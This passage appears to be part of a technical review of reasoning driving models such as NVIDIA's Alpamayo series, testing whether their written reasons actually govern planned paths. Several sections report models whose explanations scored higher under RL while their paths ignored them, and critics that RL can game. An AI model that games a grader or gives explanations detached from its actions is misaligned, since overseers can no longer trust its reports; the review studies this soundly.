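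The model can probably best handle very rare events by combining the labels with what Cosmos-Reason learned in earlier training. At 40 km/h, an event that happens once per million kilometres would appear about three times in NVIDIA's 80,000 hours of driving, so the dataset could contain at most a few traces about it. But Cosmos-Reason may already recognise a ladder, and Chain of Causation contains many examples of cars moving over for other obstacles. If the model describes the ladder as an obstacle in its lane, it can use a response it has already learned. A model that outputs only a path could in principle make the same connection internally, but it isn't trained to.

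*Alpamayo-R1* lists explicit counterfactual reasoning as a potential benefit of text but leaves developing it to future work. The paper suggests adding a *world model*, a network that predicts how a scene would unfold. With an accurate world model, the car could compare its plan for the recorded scene with its plan for the same scene without the ball.

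## What reasoning models have gained on rare scenarios

NVIDIA's researchers compared Alpamayo-R1 with versions of the same model that plan a path without giving reasons. Alpamayo-R1 planned paths closer to the human driver's, and its advantage was largest in difficult scenes. It also had fewer mishaps in simulation, but mainly because other cars rear-ended it less often. Later Alpamayo models score higher, but NVIDIA changed several things between versions, and the largest gain it reports came from reinforcement learning in simulation.

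### Planned paths with and without reasons

Most of the comparisons in *Alpamayo-R1* use a model with 0.5 billion parameters, a twentieth the size of the version NVIDIA later released. The researchers fine-tuned one pre-trained driving model on Chain of Causation clips in three ways. One version learned to output only a path, another to name its manoeuvre before the path, and the third to write full reasons before the path. The test clips came from regions excluded from the training data.

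The table gives minADE in metres. Some versions also received the planned route.

| Test scenes | Path only | Manoeuvre, then path | Reasons, then path | Reduction with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no route | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 | 1.6% |
| Ordinary, no route, 3-billion-parameter model | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 | 7.0% |
| Ordinary, with route | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 4.8% |
| Challenging, with route | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 | 12.7% |

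The last two rows are the paper's best evidence that stated causes help with unusual driving. The gain was more than twice as large in the challenging scenes. This fits the idea that stated causes add information missing from the recordings, because that information should matter most where the recordings are least useful.

However, about half of that gain (0.066 of 0.126 metres) appeared when the model only named a manoeuvre, such as "slow down and keep left", without giving a cause. Naming a manoeuvre may help by committing the model to one decision before it plans the details. It may also make the model's six proposed paths more varied, because each can start from a different manoeuvre. More varied paths can improve minADE, which counts only the best of the six, even though the car can follow only one.

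An average improvement of 12.6 centimetres could come from slightly more accurate paths everywhere, which would hardly affect safety. It could also come from a better decision in one scene out of 20, such as waiting instead of pulling out, if that brought the model's path 2.5 metres closer to the human one. The paper gives no error bars for these figures, and Codevilla and colleagues found that chance alone can produce large differences between training runs.

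The comparison also doesn't show when the reasons help. They might help while the car drives, because the model plans from its own text. Or they might help only during training, by teaching the network to notice cones and pedestrians. To find out, the researchers would have needed a model that trained on reasons but planned without writing any.

### Counting mishaps in 75 scenes

The researchers also tested the models in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator, on 75 scenes of 20 seconds each with a lot of interaction between road users. The other road users repeated their recorded movements, and a run ended when the car left the road or had a *close encounter* with one of them.

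The *AlpaSim score* is the average distance in kilometres between such events. The at-fault version excludes close encounters in which another car approached from behind.

| Measure | Path only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Close encounters | 17% ± 3 (about 13 scenes) | 11% ± 2 (about 8 scenes) |
| Left the road | 4% ± 3 (3 scenes) | 3% ± 2 (about 2 scenes) |
| AlpaSim score | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
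| AlpaSim score, at fault only | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

The versions of the *Alpamayo-R1* paper differ on the first two rows. The October 2025 version swaps their labels, so the fall from 17% to 11% refers to leaving the road. The abstract of the January 2026 version gives a 35% reduction in close encounters, which matches a fall from 17% to 11%. *Training Cars to Reason*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also describes the 17% and 11% as close encounters.

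The January reading is almost certainly right, because the October labels don't fit the scores. If those labels were correct, the path-only model left the road in 17% of scenes and had close encounters in 4%. Ignoring every close encounter would then reduce the total from 21% to 17% and raise the score from 0.38 to only about 0.47. The paper reports 0.86 for the at-fault version, which requires ignoring events in about 12% of scenes. That is possible only if close encounters were the more common event.

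By the same arithmetic, the path-only model had about 16 events in the 75 scenes, roughly 7 of them its own fault. The model with reasons had between 10 and 11, about 6 of them its own fault. Nearly all the improvement was therefore in close encounters from behind, which fell from about 9 to between 4 and 5.

As in Lu and colleagues' simulator, the recorded cars cannot brake for a policy that drives more slowly than the human driver did. The drop in close encounters from behind therefore suggests that the model with reasons hesitated less or kept better pace with traffic. This is useful because needless braking also causes crashes on real roads. But a real driver behind would often have slowed down, and the at-fault score barely changed, so it is not evidence that the reasons helped the car avoid hazards ahead.

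If the error bars are standard errors, the difference of 6 percentage points in close encounters has an uncertainty of about 3.6 points, so it could be due to chance. AlpaSim's images also become less reliable away from the recorded path, so the researchers excluded any event more than four metres from it. A crash might therefore not count as a failure if the car had first swerved across the next lane to avoid a fallen ladder.

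NVIDIA also tested Alpamayo-R1 on city streets. The paper reports that the model ran fast enough and drove successfully, but it does not compare the model's failure rate with that of a path-only model. A few successful drives would also be little evidence of how the model handles events that happen once per million kilometres.

### Rewarding good reasons made the driving less consistent

The open-loop comparison used models trained by imitation. The researchers also applied RL to a 0.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote reasons, adding one reward at a time. Of the model's six predicted paths, they evaluated the one to which the model assigned the highest probability, which is closer than minADE to how a car would use the model.

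| Training | Path error (ADE) | Grade for reasons (0–5) | Path matches reasons | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| RL, reward for reasons | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| RL, rewards for reasons and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| RL, rewards for reasons, consistency and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

When training rewarded only the model's stated reasons, their grade rose by 45%, but the model's path then matched those reasons in barely half of cases, and the path error rose slightly. The model had learned to write better explanations but not to follow them, so judging it by its text would have greatly overstated its improvement.

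The score may also be too high, because the evaluation used the same kind of critic and the same marking scheme as the reward. RL tends to teach a model to produce whatever such a critic scores highly, including phrases that sound right, so this score is weaker evidence than one from human judges would be.

The consistency reward gives the most encouraging result. It brought the match between paths and reasons to 85% and reduced the path error from 2.19 to 1.92 metres, although neither of the rewards used at that stage measured distance from the human path. The most likely explanation is that the reasons already contained useful information that the model had not been using to plan its paths. A control with the consistency reward alone would have made this clearer, because the text and the path can also match when both are simple. For example, a model that usually writes "keep lane" and then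 keeps its lane would score well on consistency.

The consistency reward barely changed the rate of close encounters. The rate fell from 6.9% to 3.7% in total, and 2.5 points of that fall came with the safety reward, which penalises unsafe paths directly. Gao and colleagues found something similar with RAD, whose collision rate improved only when the reward included a penalty for hitting moving road users. NVIDIA's experiment did not include a path-only model trained with the same safety reward, so it does not show whether the model's reasons made that reward more effective.

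Even after all three rewards, the path contradicted the reasons in about one case in six.

### Other changes that helped as much

*Alpamayo-R1* also reports the effects of changes unrelated to stating causes. The experiments used different test sets and training budgets, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Change | minADE before | minADE after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons instead of path only (ordinary scenes, with route) | 0.834 m | 0.794 m | 4.8% |
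| Route given to the path-only model (ordinary scenes) | 0.971 m | 0.834 m | 14% |
| 2 million training clips instead of 100,000 | 1.016 m | 0.874 m | 14% |
| 7 billion parameters instead of 0.5 billion | – | – | 11% |
| Path from flow matching instead of tokens | 0.681 m | 0.644 m | 5.4% |

In ordinary scenes, telling the model where it was going reduced the error about three times as much as having it generate an explanation. Most of the benefit from extra data came from the first 500,000 clips. With the number of training steps held constant, going from 100,000 clips to 500,000 reduced the error to 0.880 metres, and a further fourfold increase reduced it by less than a centimetre.

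Flow matching, shown in the last row, had a much larger effect in simulation than on recordings. It raised the at-fault AlpaSim score from 0.59 ± 0.17 to 1.27 ± 0.34. The share of paths with comfortable acceleration rose from 44% to 97%. By comparison, adding reasons raised the at-fault score from 0.86 to 0.87.

Larger models may also benefit more from reasons. Without a route, the path-only model did no better with 3 billion parameters than with 0.5 billion, while the model with reasons improved by about 5%. A larger language model may write better explanations or use them better. This is a single comparison, though, and in the separate test of model size, larger networks planned better paths.

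Generating reasons also takes time. Alpamayo-R1 needed 99 milliseconds per plan, while the path-only model needed 29. In 99 milliseconds, the path-only model could have replanned three times, or NVIDIA could have used a larger path-only model. The researchers did not compare models with equal computing time, which would be the fairer test because a car has limited computing power and must react quickly when, for example, a child runs into the road.

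### Alpamayo 1.5 and 2 Super

Alpamayo 1.5 came out in March 2026, after Alpamayo 1, the first public version. Unlike Alpamayo 1, it was trained with RL, and it has a newer core language model. Its training data includes about four times as many reasoning traces, as well as data from public driving datasets. It can also follow navigation instructions.

NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo 1 has an AlpaSim score of 0.73 ± 0.01 on 910 scenes and a minADE of 1.22 metres on 937 challenging samples. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) reports 0.81 ± 0.01 and 1.11 metres for the newer model, improvements of 11% and 9%. The AlpaSim improvement is well outside the error bars, but too much else changed between the models to attribute either improvement to better reasoning.

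The Alpamayo 1.5 page also repeats the 12% improvement over a path-only model, but that figure comes from the 0.5-billion-parameter comparison, and there is a leftover note beside it about updating it for the 10-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA's pages for the larger models do not compare them with path-only models of the same size, so the clearest evidence that reasoning helps still comes from the smallest model.

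NVIDIA (2026) announced Alpamayo 2 Super in June 2026. It combines a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with a 2-billion-parameter action expert and can use up to seven cameras, so that it also sees what is beside and behind the car. NVIDIA has tested it against Alpamayo 1.5:

| Measure | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|
| AlpaSim score, 913 scenes | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |
| minADE at 6.4 seconds, 1,434 challenging samples | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
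| Reasoning score on rare scenes | 0.414 | 0.433 |
| Answers to questions about driving videos (LingoQA) | 74.2 | 79.2 |

Tripling the size of the model improved its answers about driving more clearly than its driving. The path error fell by half a centimetre, and the change in AlpaSim score was smaller than its uncertainty. The reasoning benchmark shows a related gap between explaining and driving, since GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, scored 0.502 on it, higher than either of NVIDIA's specialised models. Size is also a doubtful explanation for good driving because a small imitation policy has outscored both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5.

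NVIDIA lists an AlpaSim score of 0.81 for Alpamayo 1.5 on one page and 1.37 on another, with nearly the same number of scenes. Both pages list the same LingoQA score, 74.2, so they probably describe the same model tested under different conditions. AlpaSim scores from different pages therefore should not be compared, and the rise from 0.73 to 1.50 within a year does not show that performance doubled.

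If the score is still defined as it was in the original paper, 1.50 means one and a half kilometres between events. This shows that the model is far from handling difficult scenes reliably. It is not an estimate of how often a car using the model would fail on the road, because the scenes are much harder than average driving and many of the events may be another car's fault.

### Learning from the consequences

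In AlpaGym, NVIDIA's system for closed-loop RL, a model drives repeatedly in AlpaSim and earns rewards for how each drive turns out, not for plans in recorded scenes. As in DAgger, the model has to handle situations its own mistakes created, but it learns from rewards instead of an expert's corrections.

NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* says AlpaGym also includes a learned traffic model, so other cars can respond to the policy. This should reduce the collisions from behind that complicated the 75-scene test. NVIDIA recommends starting with a simple reward that combines progress with penalties for serious failures. Lu and colleagues' reward left out progress.

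The first published gain is large. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model with a 2-billion-parameter core small enough to run on a car's own computer. Closed-loop RL improved its driving in simulation by 48.9% over the best version without it. For comparison, the score in the AlpaSim simulator rose by about 11% from Alpamayo 1 to 1.5 and about 9% from 1.5 to 2 Super.

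A large percentage gain is easier from a low starting point, and a small model may have had more to learn. Better reasoning may also have contributed, because NVIDIA used a model called AlpaJudge to grade reasoning traces and supply rewards while developing Edge. Still, the result fits the earlier ablation, in which the largest safety gain came from rewarding safe driving directly.

Alpamayo 2 Edge writes reasons only when needed. This saves time in routine driving, and NVIDIA reports a delay of 160 to 190 milliseconds between camera image and planned path on its in-car computer. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.2 to 2.6 metres in that time. The approach makes sense if reasons help mainly in difficult scenes, as the minADE results suggest. However, the model has to identify a scene as difficult before it has reasoned about it, so it could skip reasoning for an unfamiliar hazard that looks routine,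 such as a grey ladder on a grey road.

### Results from other groups

WOD-E2E, the dataset for which Xu and colleagues kept only about 0.03% of Waymo's driving logs, tests rare scenes differently. Human raters scored alternative paths through each scene from 0 to 10, because a scene can have several sensible responses. A model's path gets the score of a rated path if the two are close enough, and loses points as it moves further away.

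Suppose a fire engine blocks the lane, and the raters give 9 to waiting behind it, 8 to moving slowly around it and 2 to passing it at full speed. A model that moves slowly around the fire engine gets about 8, even if the recorded driver waited. Under minADE, the same plan could count as a large error.

Poutine, a model by Rowe and colleagues (2025) that writes an explanation before its path, won Waymo's 2025 challenge on this dataset. *Alpamayo-R1* cites the win as evidence that reasoning combined with RL works well in the long tail. The win is good evidence for the combination in scenes that really are rare, but it does not isolate the effect of the explanations, because the competing models also differed in size, data and training. The test is also open-loop.

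Researchers outside NVIDIA have also run the Alpamayo models in AlpaSim. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) describes a vision-language model paired with a separate planner and tests it under the same conditions as Alpamayo-R1 and 1.5.

| Measure | Qwen-Drive-1.0 after RL | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close encounters, all | 41% | 37% |
| Close encounters, at fault | 11% | 11% |
| AlpaSim score, all events | 0.16 | 0.23 |
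| AlpaSim score, at fault only | 0.37 | 0.45 |

Alpamayo 1.5 was at fault in fewer than a third of its close encounters. This supports the interpretation above of NVIDIA's 75-scene test, where most events also seem to have been the other car's fault. Alpamayo 1.5's scores of 0.23 and 0.45 are also far below those NVIDIA reports, which is another reason to compare models only within a single test.

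RL had a mixed effect on Qwen-Drive-1.0. It halved the share of scenes in which the car left the road, from 24% to 12%, lower than for either Alpamayo model, and raised the at-fault score from 0.27 to 0.37. But progress fell from 54% to 48%, and close encounters of all kinds became slightly more common. A slower car leaves the road less often but gets hit from behind more often, at least by traffic that cannot brake, so some of the gain may come from caution rather than better decisions.

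NVIDIA has also set up a public AlpaSim challenge, in which a scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the recorded route. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), a technical report on one team's system for the challenge, found that the team's vision-language-action model lost more points to collisions than to anything else in early tests. Most of the collisions involved a slower or stationary car ahead that the model had not planned to brake for. The team added a separate module that detects objects in the camera images and brakes when the driving model fails to slow down.

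## Whether the stated reasons govern the driving: two tests from 2026

Suppose a driving model writes that it will slow down for a cyclist, and then slows down. The sentence may have had no influence on the path, because the model can plan directly from the images. A removal test, in which an experimenter takes something away and checks whether the output changes, can help show whether it did. If the reasons govern the driving, replacing them should change the path. If the reasons are also true, removing the cyclist from the scene should change both the reasons and the path, while removing an irrelevant parked car should change neither.

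Two studies from 2026 tested whether a model's stated reasons govern its driving. In one, Alpamayo 1.5 planned the same path whatever reasons the researchers gave it, although they tried this in only one scene. In the other, small models that learned to consider what might have happened chose to stop more often but became no better at identifying which object mattered.

### Deleting road users that don't matter

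In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) applied a removal test to models that predict paths in traffic. Five people watched each 20-second recording and marked every road user that influenced Waymo's car. A road user counted as causal if at least one of the five marked it, and on average only 13% of road users qualified. The researchers then deleted all the others and had several models predict the car's path again.

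These deletions should have made no difference, but they changed the models' minADE by an average of 0.07 to 0.23 metres, or 25% to 38% of the original error. These are averages of absolute changes, since the error fell in many scenes and rose in others. In most scenes the error barely changed, but in a few it changed by more than a metre. In one scene, the model no longer predicted the right turn that the car made. Training on more data helped, as did randomly deleting irrelevant road users during training.

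Some of the change may be ordinary distribution shift, because a street without its parked cars and distant traffic is unusual. The labels also leave out indirect causes. When a car was behind a queue of five others, the labellers had to mark only the nearest one. NVIDIA's annotators later showed a similar preference for the immediate cause.

Schofield and colleagues used the same labels to test the traffic simulator TrafficBots V1.5. When they made the ego vehicle repeat its recorded path, the realism score changed by 0.042 for the road users that mattered to the ego vehicle and by 0.025 for those the usual benchmark evaluates. The simulator was therefore less stable for the road users that a policy most needs to learn to handle.

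### A green light, a pedestrian and a parked car

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested both the answers and the paths of models that explain themselves, which neither of the earlier tests included. It sorts the visible things in a scene by their effect on the ego vehicle. In its example, the car approaches a junction with a green light overhead, a pedestrian beside the crossing and a vehicle parked on the right.

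- The green light is *active*. If it had been missing throughout the previous two seconds, the car's speed, acceleration or change of heading would now be different.
- The pedestrian is *dormant*. They don't affect the car yet, but would if they stepped into the road, and they could do so within half a second.
- The parked vehicle is a *distractor*. It is neither active nor dormant.

The rules keep the number of dormant things manageable by counting only changes that a road user could make by its own action, and only if that road user already seems to be heading for the car's path. They explicitly exclude mechanical accidents such as cargo falling from a truck. A ladder working loose on a truck in the next lane would therefore not make the truck dormant, although a careful driver might already be keeping away from it.

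The benchmark has 7,285 questions about scenes from nuScenes. They cover Pearl's three levels and a preliminary one, discovery, and include questions like these:

- **Discovery:** Which of these things is affecting the car now?
- **Association:** Is the large truck on the parallel road the reason for the car's speed?
- **Intervention:** Would the car behave differently if someone removed the parked vehicle?
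- **Counterfactual:** The car drove on. Would it have done so if the light had been red?

Some answers require working out how one change affects the rest of the scene. For example, if a red light turned green, the car waiting in front would drive off, but a car in the next lane waiting for a signal outside the picture would stay where it is.

For 1,000 altered scenes, the benchmark also provides a reference path. The model receives the original images and a description of the change, such as a red light instead of a green one, and must plan a new path. Its score is the average distance between its path and the reference path.

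### Good answers without good paths

Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general-purpose vision-language models. About 83% of the questions have a yes-or-no answer and the rest have four options, so guessing would be right 45.8% of the time. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than guessing. The table shows five of the 13 models. Path errors are in metres, and the last column covers the 209 altered scenes that test intervention.

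| Model | Correct answers | Path error, original scenes | Path error, altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 (general-purpose) | 70.6% | 1.79 | 3.46 |
| OpenREAD | 63.8% | 3.97 | 4.34 |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 | 2.90 |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 2.91 | 1.97 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 | 2.70 |

Across all 13 models, the correlation between correct answers and path error in the original scenes was about −0.1. UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths but came seventh on the questions. These results show that an accurate path is poor evidence that a model can answer causal questions. The two abilities may still be related, because with so few models the data would also fit a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

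For example, Alpamayo 1.5 had the fourth-lowest path error in the original scenes and the second-lowest in the altered ones, but it answered fewer questions correctly than random guessing would. It did especially badly on yes-or-no questions about whether a conspicuous but irrelevant object was causing the car's behaviour, getting 16.7% right when guessing would get about half. It must therefore have favoured the wrong answer or given many answers that the scoring program could not read, which counted as wrong. Its training may have encouraged it to accept false causes, because Chain of Causation teaches a model to name the causes of a decision but not to reject irrelevant objects.

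Formatting can greatly affect scores. Another model, Orion, got 0% on the multiple-choice questions, a score Chembu and colleagues attribute to unreadable answers. The timing of the images may also have put Alpamayo 1.5 at a disadvantage. Its predecessor's four frames per camera covered 0.4 seconds, while the benchmark's frames are half a second apart. If Alpamayo 1.5 was designed for the same timing as its predecessor and nobody corrected for the difference, other cars would appear to move about five times too fast.

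Training for driving seems to have made the models somewhat worse at answering questions. Chembu and colleagues compared four of them with the general-purpose models they were built on. OpenREAD lost 2.3 percentage points, RecogDrive lost 8.7, UniDrive-VLA lost 11.2 and Alpamayo 1.5 lost 33.7. RecogDrive's comparison is approximate because it uses an older version of the general-purpose model. Some loss is unsurprising, since later training on paths and short driving explanations does little to preserve a model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

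The reliability of the scores depends on the reference answers. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, drafted a causal graph of each scene, and people then checked it. They edited 46% of the 3,189 graphs, mostly to change which things counted as causes. The drafts were therefore unreliable, but the reviewers did not simply approve them. In a later audit, annotators who could not see the official answers disagreed with only 3 of 365. People agreed less about which things were dormant. One automatic rule also treats road users behind the car as distractors, which would be wrong for an approaching ambulance.

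The reference paths are weaker evidence than the answers. Claude placed the points along each path while programs checked for collisions, lane position and abrupt movements. Each path is therefore one reasonable way to drive, not a record of what a person would have done. The task is also odd for a driving model, because the images still show a green light when the text describes a red one. Alpamayo 1.5's path stayed essentially the same in 34% of altered scenes and changed appropriately in 16.8%, but on a real road it might be right to trust the cameras over contradictory text.

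### Replacing the reasons

Chembu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the reasons govern the path, using a scene in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced each model's own reasons with five invented ones in turn, which called for caution because of a pedestrian, emergency braking for a red light, fast acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. A model that planned from its reasons would have produced five clearly different paths.

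Alpamayo 1.5 produced nearly the same path each time, and deleting its reasons made no visible difference. OpenREAD's paths also stayed the same when it could use the images, but they varied more when the researchers hid them. This suggests that OpenREAD can plan from text but relies mainly on images when it has them.

Alpamayo 1.5's path did not change even when the researchers hid both the images and the car's recent motion, leaving little but the text. Either its planner ignores the reasons, or the test setup kept the replacement text from reaching the planner. OpenREAD's response shows that the text reached its planner, but no result shows this for Alpamayo 1.5. A single scene also can't show how often a model ignores its reasons, and driving straight through a green light is an easy case because the images leave little doubt about what to do.

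An earlier study found a similar disconnect in many more scenes. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, collected about 50,000 examples covering 61 kinds of driving situation. GPT-4.1 wrote an explanation for each one, using the true positions of nearby objects and the path the human driver then took. The researchers then trained models with different parts of this information missing.

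Leaving out the explanations changed the planning scores only slightly, while leaving out the car's own motion and navigation goal reduced them a lot. A model trained only on a text description of the car's motion, recent path and goal, without images or explanations, did at least as well as one trained on everything. This model resembles Ego-MLP, the network that planned well on nuScenes without seeing the road. Further training with reinforcement learning did not make the explanations matter more.

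This comparison shows that learning to explain added little to the planning score. But the model trained without explanations is a different model, so one that does write explanations might still follow them. Song and colleagues also examined which parts of the text and images the models used while planning, and found that the models relied mainly on the car's motion and goal. That supports their conclusion that the explanations are a by-product, although it is less direct evidence than replacing the text would give.

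### A model that revises its own plan

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) offer evidence in *Counterfactual VLA* that text can govern a path. Their model, CF-VLA, comes from NVIDIA and is similar in size and design to Alpamayo-R1. It first writes a timetable of manoeuvres for the next 6.4 seconds, such as keeping its speed and lane. It can then reason about what would happen if it followed this plan, write a revised timetable and produce a path from that. In one example, the car would carry on towards a crossing pedestrian under the first plan, but slows down and waits under the revised one.

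To create the training examples, the researchers ran an earlier version of CF-VLA twice on each recorded scene, once with its own manoeuvres and once with the human driver's. They kept scenes in which its own manoeuvres led to an error above half a metre and the human driver's manoeuvres reduced it. They then used a larger language model to generate explanations of why the first plan was worse and how to change it. They also trained CF-VLA on ordinary examples without explanations, so it learned to reconsider its plan only some of the time.

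The table shows path errors in metres for versions that did not receive the route. Each model proposed six paths. The first column of figures is minADE, and the second is the average error over all six.

| Version | Best of six | Average of six |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.928 | 1.828 |
| Manoeuvres, then path | 0.841 | 1.622 |
| Same, with extra training on the selected scenes | 0.791 | 1.504 |
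| CF-VLA, never reconsiders | 0.790 | 1.489 |
| CF-VLA, chooses when to reconsider | 0.765 | 1.561 |
| CF-VLA, always reconsiders | 0.932 | 2.114 |
| Manoeuvres, then path, with the human driver's manoeuvres supplied | 0.483 | 0.997 |

In the last row, the researchers intervened on the text by replacing the model's manoeuvres with the correct ones. The error fell by more than 40%, so the path clearly depends on what the model has written. This contrasts with the result for Alpamayo 1.5, perhaps because CF-VLA generates its path as further tokens in the same sequence, while Alpamayo has a separate action expert. But a detailed timetable of the driver's manoeuvres already contains much of the answer. The result shows that the path follows the stated *actions*, which is easier to achieve than making it follow the stated *causes*.

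The benefit of reconsidering is much smaller. CF-VLA's best path was 17.6% closer to the human driver's than the path-only model's best path, but most of this improvement came from writing manoeuvres and from extra training on difficult scenes. With reconsideration switched off, the best path's error rose by only 2.5 centimetres, and the average error across all six paths fell by 7 centimetres. A car can follow only one path, so it is unclear whether reconsidering would have improved the driving.

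Peng and colleagues also report fewer collisions between the planned paths and other road users' recorded paths. The collision rate was 2.44% for the path-only model, 2.24% for the model with manoeuvres and about 1.9% for CF-VLA, which is about 20% lower than the first and 15% lower than the second. The paper's figure of a 25% to 30% reduction comes from comparing a path-only model that did not receive the route with a version of CF-VLA that did. All of these tests were open-loop.

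CF-VLA reconsidered its plan in about 15% of scenes, mostly difficult ones. Forcing it to reconsider in every scene made it perform worse than the path-only model. In training, an explanation appeared only when the first plan was bad, so the model had probably learned to treat any plan it reconsidered as bad.

### Learning to stop more often

In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Hayeon Oh and Donghwan Lee of KAIST, a South Korean university, question whether this is counterfactual reasoning. They point out that the question of what will happen if the car follows a plan is about an intervention, not a past event.

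To study genuine counterfactuals, the researchers used 8,005 dashcam videos of accidents and ordinary driving. They trained two versions of each of five vision-language models. Both versions described the video, said whether there was an accident and whether the ego vehicle was involved, and chose one of three actions: stop, slow down or keep going. One version also wrote a counterfactual question and its answer before choosing. For example, the question might be what would have happened if a pedestrian had obeyed the signal, and the answer might be that there would have been no collision.

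The table gives the percentage of correct choices without and with counterfactual reasoning. The last column averages the results for all three actions, weighted by each action's share of the test videos.

| Model | Should stop | Should keep going | All videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 20.4 → 26.2 | 78.0 → 67.2 | 51.4 → 46.4 |
| InternVL2-2B | 17.3 → 26.5 | 83.2 → 78.8 | 51.6 → 52.6 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 20.1 → 27.8 | 74.3 → 73.8 | 48.5 → 50.7 |
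| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21.7 → 45.7 | 59.3 → 45.1 | 44.6 → 43.2 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 16.9 → 30.0 | 69.7 → 53.8 | 45.8 → 41.9 |

Every model became better at recognising when to stop and worse at recognising when to keep going. Overall accuracy rose slightly for two models and fell for three. This looks more like a general shift towards caution than a better understanding of the scenes. On ordinary videos without accidents, the version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with counterfactual reasoning wrongly chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, compared with 25% without it.

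The shift persisted after reinforcement learning. Oh and Lee's reward gave extra credit for stopping correctly, which could have encouraged the shift. But when they removed that part of the reward, Qwen2.5-VL-3B with counterfactual reasoning still recognised 17.7 percentage points more of the necessary stops than the version without it.

They then tested whether the models had learned what causes accidents. They measured which parts of the image had influenced the words in the models' answers, and how much those parts overlapped with the object that caused the accident. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered questions about what to do, the overlap was 17.4% without counterfactual reasoning and 17.5% with it. After some kinds of reinforcement learning, the difference was a little larger, but never more than a few percentage points.

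The removal test gave a similar result. Oh and Lee hid either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object, or a patch of background, and counted how often the chosen action changed. People changed their decision most often when the cause was hidden. With counterfactual reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its action in 52% of videos when it couldn't see the cause, 55% when it couldn't see an irrelevant object, and 52% when it couldn't see a patch of background. Without counterfactual reasoning, all three figures were about 46%.

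A model that changes its answer half the time when a patch of background is removed is unstable, whatever it has learned about causes. Some of the changes may be random, since these models can give different answers to the same input. Running each unaltered video twice would show how often answers change by chance. If most of the changes are random, the test could have missed a small response to the true cause.

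The models were small, with between one and seven billion parameters, and none was a finished driving system. In half of the test videos the right action was to keep going, so always choosing it would score 50%, and most of the models did no better. When a model can barely do the task, it is hard to tell whether counterfactual reasoning helps it understand an accident. With only three actions, the experiment also can't distinguish a well-judged swerve from driving straight on.

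The labels add some uncertainty. Another language model wrote them, and people found serious errors in 14 of 100. Oh and Lee report the same trends on the other 86, but for one of the five models, correct stops fell instead of rising. The reported percentages imply that only nine of the 86 videos required a stop, so this check provides only weak evidence.

To test steering as well, Oh and Lee compared models trained with and without counterfactual reasoning on an existing driving dataset. In scenes where the human driver moved at least 0.3 metres sideways, the model trained without counterfactual reasoning moved that far in 17.9% of cases, compared with only 6.0% for the model trained with it. Since most driving in such datasets is nearly straight, steering less can lower the average path error, but it would be less useful when the safest response to an obstacle, such as a fallen ladder,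 is to go around it.

In these results, the text seems to have influenced the models' decisions, but not according to what it meant. When Oh and Lee added unrelated, harmless text to ordinary videos, Qwen2.5-VL-3B with counterfactual reasoning braked even more often, in 79% of them. Text about a hazard had a smaller effect. In the test of Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, the text had no visible influence on the path.

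### Can better rewards connect reasons to actions?

Training might fix both faults. NVIDIA's consistency reward increased how often Alpamayo-R1's paths matched its reasons, to 85%, and a better judge could reward reasons that are true of the scene. But a match between reasons and path doesn't prove that one influenced the other, because the images could determine both. If the text and the path each reflected the correct manoeuvre in 92% of scenes, independently of each other, they would match about 85% of the time (0.92 × 0.92) even if the planner never used the text.

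The fall in path error that came with the reward is better evidence. The clearest evidence would come from replacing the stated reasons in many scenes, before and after this training, and measuring how much the path changed each time. Song and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment doesn't settle whether the reasons govern the driving, because they rewarded accurate paths and correctly formatted answers but not agreement between the reasons and the path.

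Chembu and colleagues suspect that the consistency reward taught Alpamayo 1.5 to give only reasons that suit ordinary driving, which would explain its large loss on causal questions. They base this on a comparison of three models that differed in many other ways, and they did not retrain any of them with a different reward. They also assume that Alpamayo 1.5 was trained with the same rewards as Alpamayo-R1. Testing Alpamayo 1, which had no reinforcement learning, would be a simple first check, although its core language model is also different.

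During training, a language model graded OpenREAD's answers to open-ended questions about driving separately from its path. OpenREAD lost only 2.3 points on the causal questions, but replacing its reasons did not change its path while it could see the road. Rewarding correct answers may keep a model's explanations accurate without making the planner use them. Oh and Lee also distinguish reasons that match the images from reasons that guide the car.

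If further training did make the path follow the text, engineers could learn about the car's decisions by reading its reasons. The car would brake when the model wrote that a ball had rolled into the road, and deleting that sentence would stop it from braking. But the car would also brake for a ball that the model described but that wasn't there, so engineers would still need to remove real balls from the images and check that the sentence disappeared. A closer connection also makes bad reasoning more harmful. When Peng and colleagues forced CF-VLA to reconsider every plan, its path followed the unnecessary revisions, and its error rose by 22%.

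## A small imitation policy that outscored reasoning models

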